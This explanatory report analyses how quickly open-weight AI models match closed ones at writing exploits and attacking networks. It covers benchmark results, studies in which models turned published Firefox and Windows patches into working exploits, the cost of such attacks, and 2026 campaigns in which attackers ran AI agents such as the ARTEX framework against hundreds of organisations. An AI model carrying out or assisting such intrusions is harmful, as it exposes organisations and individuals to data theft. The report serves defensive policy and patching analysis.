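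- **14 August:** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking skills.
- **28 August:** Z.ai published the weights, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report. This was 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.
- **29 September:** Anthropic published its own comparison of the two models.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that both have strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026) reported the result in the trade press under the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

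Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to closed models, and gains if customers and governments come to see downloadable ones as dangerous, so its comparison needs support from others. Other organizations' test results support the similarity it reports between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on exploits. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% when CAISI tested it for the July assessment. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3 at 52%. CAISI's September assessment put it at about 61%, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task while the Japanese testers allowed only one. The scores are too close, and the methods too different, to rank the two models.

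There is less evidence on whole attacks. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. A model can evidently catch up at writing exploits for known flaws before it catches up at planning and carrying out long operations.

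Findings about the spread of these skills also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the Japanese institute published a study of GLM-5.2 and concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for download for five weeks. The institute tested it and published a second study on 30 October. GLM-5.2 had not reached the highest level of control on any of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 reached it on eight and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, reached it on one.

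### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly more than for two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On this test alone, there appears to be no lag. But KIberblick points out that in the same table of Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 is well behind both models at turning flaws into working exploits.

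Epoch's figure and the 143 days in the Mythos case may describe the same gap, measured to different end dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as today's best open-weight model matching the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Read literally, that means counting back from late October to late March or April, around the announcement of Mythos Preview. Counting back from the publication of GLM-5.3's weights instead would shorten the gap by nearly two months, to something close to 143 days.

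The way testers connect a model to its tools can affect its score more than anything else. In the Japanese institute's first trial, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, which would have made it far worse than its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. The institute warns that not observing a skill under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks it, since attackers can also change the settings. AISI likewise thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

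Unreleased models, by contrast, make the estimates too short. Every measured lag starts on the day a closed model became known, but its developer had it earlier. The true gap between what the leading companies have and what anyone can download is therefore longer than four to seven months, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. Software makers outside the company can use this time to prepare only if they know that the skill exists, so a developer that hides a breakthrough for three months leaves them three months less to prepare.

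The lag may be shorter than any of these figures for someone with bad intentions. The tests compare open-weight models with closed models whose outer safeguards are off, which such a person can't normally get. He needs the best model that will help him, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks in December. If the public versions of closed models refuse most serious requests, Kimi may already be more useful for an attack, even though it is months behind in ability.

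### What the models cost to run

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones uses 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 attack got less far through the network, so the costs are not directly comparable. AISI made a fairer comparison using only the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so it may have paid different amounts.

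Newer and more capable models remain cheap to run. The Japanese institute estimated that GLM-5.3's attempts at all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679, or about $17 each, and took 74 hours of running time. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost as much and only three in ten runs succeed, each success costs about $140. A teenager or a criminal group could afford either amount.

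Most people would have to use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, because it needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, far more than a home graphics card has. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models. Epoch AI measured general performance, and nobody has published an equally careful figure for hacking.

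### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones simulates a network with no security staff or defensive software, and it imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route through it. CAISI therefore concluded from Kimi K3's single success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems when somebody directs it and gives it a way in. The result does not measure how often the model would get past a bank's security team.

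ExploitBench leaves out even more of the real world. It runs V8 without the browser's other layers of protection, so an exploit that earns full marks would not necessarily take over anyone's computer. The vulnerabilities are also public, and a model may have seen analyses of them during training, so a high score is good evidence that it can exploit N-days but not that it can find zero-days.

These omissions make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-run organisation. They matter less for measuring the lag, since the open and closed models face the same simplified test. But a real attacker can also do things the test doesn't include, such as stepping in when the model gets stuck, giving it better tools, or trying a hundred companies and pursuing the attacks that work.

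AISI has since built harder networks, and it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on some that have basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, the difference is too small to show which model is better.

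Neither model finished the hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run and found routes the designers had not intended. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a model that anyone can download will do the same in the first half of 2027.

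## What do attackers gain when software flaws are easier to exploit?

Writing an exploit for well-defended software used to take an expert weeks or months, so attackers did it only when the victim was valuable enough. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that computer security has depended on this shortage of expert labour for more than a decade. Attackers could use experts against a few rich targets or run automatic tools against thousands of ordinary ones, but designing an attack for each ordinary target took too much labour to be worthwhile. Even the thieves who took data from the credit agency Equifax needed months. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, likewise describes attackers spending many months of costly human effort to find a single bug.

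### Expert labour and the choice of victims

Studying a program, building an exploit and checking that it works cost about the same whether the attacker then uses it on ten machines or ten million. Zhuo and colleagues infer that this fixed cost kept attackers on widely used software, where they could spread it over many victims. Other costs, such as adapting the attack to each victim, recur every time. A simple formula combines the two:

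*targets needed to break even = fixed cost ÷ (success rate × gain per success − cost per attempt)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit takes $40,000 of expert time to develop, each attempt to use it costs $2, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds and brings in $1,000. The attacker earns $8 per attempt on average, so he needs 5,000 targets to break even. If a model cuts the development cost to $2,000, he needs only 250. Attacking a booking system used by 1,000 dentists would have lost him money before, but now it would be profitable.

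The cost per attempt can matter even more. If an attack brings in an average of $10 per target but takes $50 worth of somebody's time, it loses money however many targets there are. A model that does the same work for a couple of dollars makes the attack profitable, even if it isn't a particularly good hacker. Zhuo and colleagues stress that attackers are willing to fail repeatedly when each failure costs little. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026), the security writer Adrian Sanabria describes criminals whose AI-run attacks failed nine times out of ten and still cost only about $50 per success.

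Sanabria also gives an example of how many opportunities attackers used to pass up. In 2016, two criminals got hold of more than 100,000 working logins to companies' private code. They ranked the companies by website popularity and started with the top one, Uber. They had time to use only one other set of logins before they were arrested, and Sanabria estimates that 99.997% of the working logins went unused. He concludes that there were too many easy targets for the number of attackers.

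This story also suggests a limit to what criminals gain from better exploits. The two men already had far more ways into companies than they could use, because they lacked the time to search each company's files and turn what they found into money. A new exploit would have helped them little. A model that writes exploits helps attackers most against victims who are otherwise hard to break into, while small companies with poor security are affected more by automation of the other steps in an attack.

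Sean Heelan, a security researcher, expects AI to automate many of these tasks. In January 2026 he gave two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a previously unknown flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different defences. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most exploits took less than an hour, at about $30 per run. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50, or closer to $150 counting the attempts run alongside it. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan concluded that a group's ability to develop exploits will soon depend on how much computing it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs.

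His target had at most a tenth as much code as the equivalent part of a major browser, so he could not say whether the models would succeed against that larger target. Two later studies tested this, and both started from fixes that the software's makers had already published.

### Why a fix gives away the flaw

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows where the program was wrong. An attacker can compare the old and new versions, narrow the search from millions of lines of code to the few that changed, and work out the mistake from those.

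The problem is worse for open-source software such as Firefox, because its programmers work in public. A fix can appear in the published code days or weeks before users receive an update containing it, and until then even the most careful user has nothing to install. To reduce the danger, Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, without details of the flaw, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. Mozilla also normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

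This secrecy worked reasonably well when few people could do the detective work. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. The worm WannaCry, which locked computers around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, appeared about two weeks after the fix. An organisation that installed updates within ten days would have escaped both.

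But attackers were faster in the past than these examples imply. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant as showing that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Mandiant's own percentages instead imply that attackers exploited about 16 within a month and only about nine later. The analysis, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019, of which attackers first used 42%, or about 25, after a patch existed. They used 12% of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. They used two of the flaws within hours.

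Mandiant found the same pattern among 138 exploited vulnerabilities that became public in 2023. Attackers used 41 of them only after a patch was out, most often within a month, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The time to exploit was already falling before the newest models appeared. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) quotes the security firm Rapid7, which put the mean at 28.5 days, down from 61.0. A few very slow cases can distort a mean, so the halving may exaggerate the change for a typical flaw.

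These figures cover only flaws that somebody did exploit. Skilled attackers could move quickly when they wanted to, but the patch gap was tolerable mainly because there were few of them and they ignored most patches. When flaws are easier to exploit, attackers can use a given flaw sooner, and more flaws are worth their attention.

### Anthropic's test on 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues tested several Anthropic models on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. They withheld the private bug reports, so the models had to work out each flaw mainly from the published patch. They scored two stages separately. A model passed the first if it could crash the unpatched program while the patched one kept running, which showed it had found the right flaw. It passed the second if it could use the flaw to run its own code and read a secret file that a web page should never be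 able to reach.

Claude Mythos Preview passed the first stage on 14 of the 18 flaws, compared with 11 for Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, and two for the older Opus 4.5. The difference was much larger on the second stage, where Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits, Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other models wrote none.

Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues note that Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the update fixing that first flaw. The median wait across the patches was 19 days, which is short for the industry. The researchers chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders.

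The second part of the study tested models on 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities from January and February 2026. Microsoft keeps its source code secret, so the models had to work from the finished program, which is much harder to read. Mythos Preview still triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. The first crash came after 31 minutes. A crash does not give an attacker control, although Axios described this result as an exploit. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 triggered 13 each.

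Only Mythos Preview took complete control of the machine. It did so with eight exploits that cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, which is far less than a specialist's salary for weeks of work. The flaws came from two months of updates, so this is roughly four usable exploits a month, and an intruder usually needs just one.

Mythos Preview succeeded on some flaws that organisations might reasonably have left until last to patch. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one in the lowest category. A company that delays low-rated patches to install urgent ones first is relying on a judgment about which flaws human experts would find worth exploiting.

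Reliability also improved. The researchers ran the three best models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered seven of them every time. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were that consistent on only one. Reliability matters most to a novice, who can't tell why a run failed, but an unreliable model is still useful to anyone who can run it again. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten will fail ten times in a row less than 3% of the time.

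The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The researchers had chosen the security patches in advance, so no model had to pick them out from hundreds of ordinary changes. As in ExploitBench, the JavaScript component ran without the browser's other layers of protection. The Windows flaws all require the attacker to already have some access to the machine. The published times are the fastest of three attempts at each stage. An attacker can also run three attempts at once, but has to pay for all of them.

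Xiao and colleagues claim that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise. In June, hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could do this, because Mythos Preview was restricted and the researchers had tested the public models with their safeguards switched off. In September, Fasano and colleagues found similar skills in a model that anyone can download, which made the claim more serious.

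### An open-weight model against the current Firefox

In the second study, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against the whole Firefox browser. For each Firefox version, they gave the model only what was public on the day that version was released, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. They counted an attack as successful if merely opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer, which could also expose saved passwords and logins.

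GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. After an initial instruction, the model worked without help. According to Cornelißen, this included identifying the security fixes among the other changes, which Anthropic's researchers had done for their models.

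Several objections to Anthropic's study do not apply to this one. It used a model that anyone can get and tested it on current versions of the complete browser. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers presented the task as a security exercise. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox had also moved to a faster release cycle in September. Mozilla was releasing about one version a week during the test, so the model had a much shorter window than the 19 days in the spring.

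For the most recent Firefox versions, the published fixes were not enough, and GLM-5.3 also needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of 27 October, and the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks more difficult. The six successes don't show that every future version can be exploited for $1,000.

However, Cornelißen reports that the model found this second flaw unaided in every attempt. ExploitBench uses known browser flaws, so GLM-5.3's high scores on it did not show whether the model could find zero-days. It evidently found at least one, in a program with about 200 million users. If a model can supply a missing part of an attack this way, hiding or speeding up individual fixes will stop fewer attacks than it seems to.

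The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues say this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, since better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. They gave the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due for publication within days. But the failure does show that GLM-5.3 can't cheaply break every program.

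The cost of $1,000 per version also leaves out most of what the researchers spent. They spent over $100,000 on computing for Firefox, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic environment cut off from the internet. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, excluding wages. A novice would probably waste money in similar ways, but a criminal group could pay for the preparation once and reuse it for every new version. Once one group shares or sells its set-up, other attackers need to pay only the running costs.

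### How long users are exposed

The danger to a particular machine depends on whether the attacker or the owner is quicker. Counting both times from the moment the fix becomes public:

*exposure = days until installation − days until an exploit exists*

If the result is negative, the owner won and the exposure is zero.

Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates in organisations, as an example of fairly fast patching. A patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and the service forces a restart only on day 11. If an exploit takes 30 days to write, a machine that installs the patch on day 11 is never exposed to it. If the exploit takes half a day, the same machine is exposed for 10.5 days.

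| Exploit exists after | Exposure if installed on day 7 | Exposure if installed on day 11 | Exposure if installed on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | None | 60 days |
| 14 days | None | None | 76 days |
| 2 days | 5 days | 9 days | 88 days |
| Half a day | 6.5 days | 10.5 days | 89.5 days |
| 1 hour | Almost 7 days | Almost 11 days | Almost 90 days |

A machine patched on day 11 is not exposed if attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit, but it is exposed for 10.5 days if they need half a day. Cutting their time further, to an hour, adds only 11 hours of exposure. Once attackers need less than a day, getting faster hardly matters, and exposure depends almost entirely on how soon owners install the patch.

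During those 10.5 days, the attacker has an exploit that is almost as useful as a zero-day but costs only as much as an N-day. It is slightly less useful because defenders know about the flaw and can watch for attempts to exploit it or switch off the affected feature. Still, an attacker who gets a fresh exploit from each month's patches has less reason to buy zero-days or to save them for important victims.

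Installing updates quickly can't eliminate exposure when the fix becomes public before the update. If the update came 19 days after the fix and an exploit took an hour to develop, a Firefox user who restarted the moment the update arrived would still have been exposed for almost 19 days. If the wait is a week and the exploit takes between 12 hours and two days, as in Epoch AI's tests, the exposure lasts between five and six and a half days.

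Attackers may not have to wait for the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. If an exploit exists two days before the fix, the second term in the formula is negative, and a machine patched 11 days after the fix is exposed for 13 days. One programmer's experience doesn't show how often this would work. He also knew the flaw was real, whereas an attacker could waste a lot of computing on false rumours.

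Faster exploits take away most of the protection that well-run organisations gain by patching reasonably quickly. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 computers, of which 950 install a patch on day 11 and 50 wait until day 180 because they run equipment that staff can't easily stop. If attackers take 30 days to develop an exploit, the 950 are never exposed and the other 50 are exposed for 150 days each, for a total of 7,500 computer-days. If attackers take half a day, the total rises to 18,950, and 87% of the increase comes from the computers that the hospital patches promptly. The 50 slow machines were already in danger, and each is still by far the easiest to attack.

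### Devices that wait longest for a patch

An exploit that arrives a month sooner makes only a modest difference for devices that are slow to be patched. The drop in the effort needed to develop one matters more, because many of these devices were safe only as long as nobody thought they were worth an expert's time.

Xiao and colleagues consider industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices the worst placed. A factory may have only a few planned maintenance periods a year. Medical equipment often runs software that only the manufacturer may change, so a hospital that knows about a flaw has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. Other systems have been promised to customers as never being switched off. In each case, even a competent owner may be unable to install a patch within 11 days.

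Few people know that household devices such as routers and cameras contain software that needs updating, and nobody is responsible for checking. According to Cornelißen, the Epoch AI researchers are particularly worried about routers and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. In January, Heelan was almost certain that the models available then could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in less than a week. He had not tried it, and he urged government institutes to test models on such devices instead of on artificial puzzles and old flaws.

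A cheap camera holds little worth stealing, but an intruder may be able to use it to reach something more valuable. Zhuo and colleagues fear that attackers will get in through barely maintained devices, where nobody notices them, and then move to more sensitive parts of the same network. They wrote in February, before the best current models came out. The best result they gave on CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws, was 28.9%, about a third of the score that Z.ai later reported for GLM-5.3.

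Risk depends on more than exposure as the formula defines it. A factory controller on a network with no internet connection can go unpatched for years without an outsider reaching it, while a home router is online all day where anyone can find it. A long patch gap is most dangerous on a device that anyone can reach and that gives access to something valuable.

### From an exploit to a successful attack

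Neither patch study covered a complete crime. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers also need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Someone has to get Firefox users to visit the malicious page, and an intruder needs a way into an organisation before a Windows kernel exploit is useful.

The other steps in an attack reduce the benefit of faster exploits. Suppose writing an exploit used to take 30 days and the rest of the attack took 10. If a model cuts the 30 days to half a day, that stage is 60 times faster, but the total time falls from 40 days to 10.5. A machine patched on day 11 would be exposed to an actual attack for only half a day.

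Attackers can do much of the other work in advance, however. A criminal group can choose its victims and prepare its messages before it knows which flaw it will use, then wait for the next set of patches. The 10.5 days is realistic for such a group, but too high for a novice who starts from nothing on the day of the patch, unless he also uses a model for the other steps.

Heelan gives a good reason to expect those steps to be harder to automate. A model can develop an exploit on its own copy of the software, where it can fail many times without anyone noticing and can easily check whether it has succeeded. It can't practise this way on the victim's network, because one wrong move may alert the defenders, who remove the intruder and perhaps ruin the whole operation.

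Heelan was writing in January, before any model had publicly completed the simulated company networks that governments use for testing. Several have since done so, including on networks with some active protection, which makes it less likely that work inside a network will remain a human job. But those tests usually give a model ten attempts, and a real security team that notices the first may not allow a second. Heelan proposed judging progress indirectly, by watching the engineers who keep companies' live systems running. Like hackers, they work where a single mistake, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. If companies begin to hand that job to general-purpose AI models, he thinks the same models will probably be able to do much of a hacker's work inside a victim's network.

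## Are attackers already doing more damage with AI?

There was little public evidence of AI models working inside real victims' networks in January 2026, when Heelan suggested watching the engineers who run live systems, but there was plenty by December. AI has clearly made some attacks faster and let small teams attack more organisations at once. It is harder to tell whether total damage has risen, because the same people might have attacked many of the same victims without AI.

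### From writing aid to agent

Attackers first used AI much as office workers do, to write and translate messages and produce code. According to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026), attackers used AI to research victims, deceive people and develop malware (harmful software) in the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated during 2025. Most successful break-ins still resulted from human mistakes and weaknesses in organisations' systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

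An AI agent can carry out a task itself, choosing each step based on the result of the last, with little or no help from a person. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude this way, as it reported that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The remaining work may have included the most difficult decisions.

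Anthropic later gave this campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. Anthropic attributed the high score to the software the group had built around the model, which let the model link the stages of an attack by itself.

Other attackers took most of a year to catch up. In December 2025, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* said that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach". In June, written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still described attackers as "experimenting" with agents, citing a suspected Chinese group that was probing Asian technology firms. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that three barriers to criminals' use of AI had begun to fall: restricted access to good models, high costs, and little reason to change methods that already worked.

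By September, every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state spies to lone activists, had begun using agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of the hacking cases AI carried out or coordinated the attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had found and decided how to make money from it. Greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm, since in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

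### The campaigns of autumn 2026

The Chinese group in the 2025 case had to build its own software for running agents. In July 2026 a developer published a free framework called ARTEX, which turns a goal written in ordinary language into a series of actions by AI agents. The developer said it was for authorised security testing. Attackers had been using it since at least August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it.

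One of the first known campaigns targeted South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) disclosed it on 7 October, and the FBI later said the attackers had taken the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The FBI also described an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI's notice of 13 November mentions access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the text reprinted six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, and it greatly lowers the estimate of harm, because a failed sign-in may do the victim no harm.

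On 17 October, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using the AI-powered ARTEX, and it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear technology, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got inside nine of the targeted organisations.

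*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a different framework. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) says that human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or retrieved data at 10 of them.

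Several investigators found attacks that took only hours. The FBI reports that some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours after first targeting a victim. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation of another attacker, whose agents breached a company's network within hours. Google's guide for defenders, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), calls such attacks "machine-speed intrusions".

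These are individual cases, not averages, and an agent speeds up only the stages that the attacker gives it. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Kaspersky found against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the most powerful accounts. Near the end, the agent took less than an hour to spread to more machines and copy a database. A defender who noticed the original break-in would have had more than two weeks to respond.

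Most of these attackers did not use the best models available. The hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, reasonably capable and had few visible safeguards. Most attackers did not need new exploits either. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing among the usual ways in, and says no operation depended on a wholly new technique. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion on 30 November. CISA concluded that the frameworks had increased attackers' speed and the number of organisations they could attack, but had not changed their techniques or the flaws they targeted.

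So far, attackers have gained more from AI's low-cost labour than from the exploit-writing skills that laboratories measure. This fits Sanabria's point that criminals already had more ways into companies than they had time to use. It also means these campaigns are weak evidence about the effects of releasing a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

### Can novices now do what only experts could?

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. That describes the tool, but little is publicly known about the people using it. CrowdStrike did not know who had attacked the South Korean institutions. The FBI identified no attackers and announced no arrests when it issued a broader warning on 5 December, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Without knowing who the attackers are,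 investigators can't easily tell whether they are novices relying on a good tool or experts using it to save time.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its most striking example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, along with details of party donors and members. The activist then published a service that let anyone search by name for people connected to a political movement.

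Anthropic argues that a year earlier, such a campaign would have needed many skilled people. That may be right, and it suggests that one person can now do the work of a team. The case is weaker evidence that AI lets someone with no skill do the work of an expert, because an experienced programmer working alone with Claude could have achieved the same result. The activist also had to design the search service and manage several agents at once.

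The same problem arises with another of Anthropic's cases, an espionage operation against about 50 targets. Its members included two computing undergraduates in China, who were probably not beginners. One had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

Better evidence that AI can replace skill comes from criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and let it work out how the victim's systems were arranged. Anthropic says they often may not have understood those systems themselves. One of the criminals also carelessly exposed a server's address and the credentials for several accounts. Even so, the group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including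 millions of payment card records.

These people already knew how to sell stolen data and pressure victims, so they were not complete beginners either. They resemble the criminal groups in OpenAI's three tiers more than curious teenagers. A novice with an AI agent would still have to find a way to make money from a break-in.

A controlled experiment could measure the uplift for novices directly. Researchers would assign beginners at random to attack a simulated network with or without an AI model, do the same with experts, and compare how many people in each group succeeded:

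*uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI*

As an invented example, suppose 20% of beginners succeed at an attack with AI and none without it, while experts' success rate rises from 60% to 90%. The experts gain more, 30 percentage points against 20, but the beginners can now do something none of them could do before. If there are 100 beginners for every expert among those who want to attack, the beginners' smaller gain also adds far more successful attackers.

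Nobody can see how the attackers in real campaigns would have done without AI. Tests of models working alone partly make up for this. If a model can complete a simulated attack unaided, a beginner who can start the model and describe a goal has gained at least that much ability. But the beginner might choose a hopeless target or stop a run that was about to succeed.

### Do experts attack more?

The evidence about experienced attackers is clearer, because investigators sometimes know what a group did before it adopted AI. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and first saw it use AI tools in October. The group's list of targets then grew. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) explains the growth as a small team using AI to pursue more targets than it could manage by hand, with no major change in its mission.

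The agents were probably cheap to run. In one break-in, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times as many as a full run on AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones. At the price AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, that would cost roughly $17. The real cost is unknown because CrowdStrike counted only the planning agents' tokens and the group also used a second commercial model. Even a bill 100 times higher would be small for a state-backed group.

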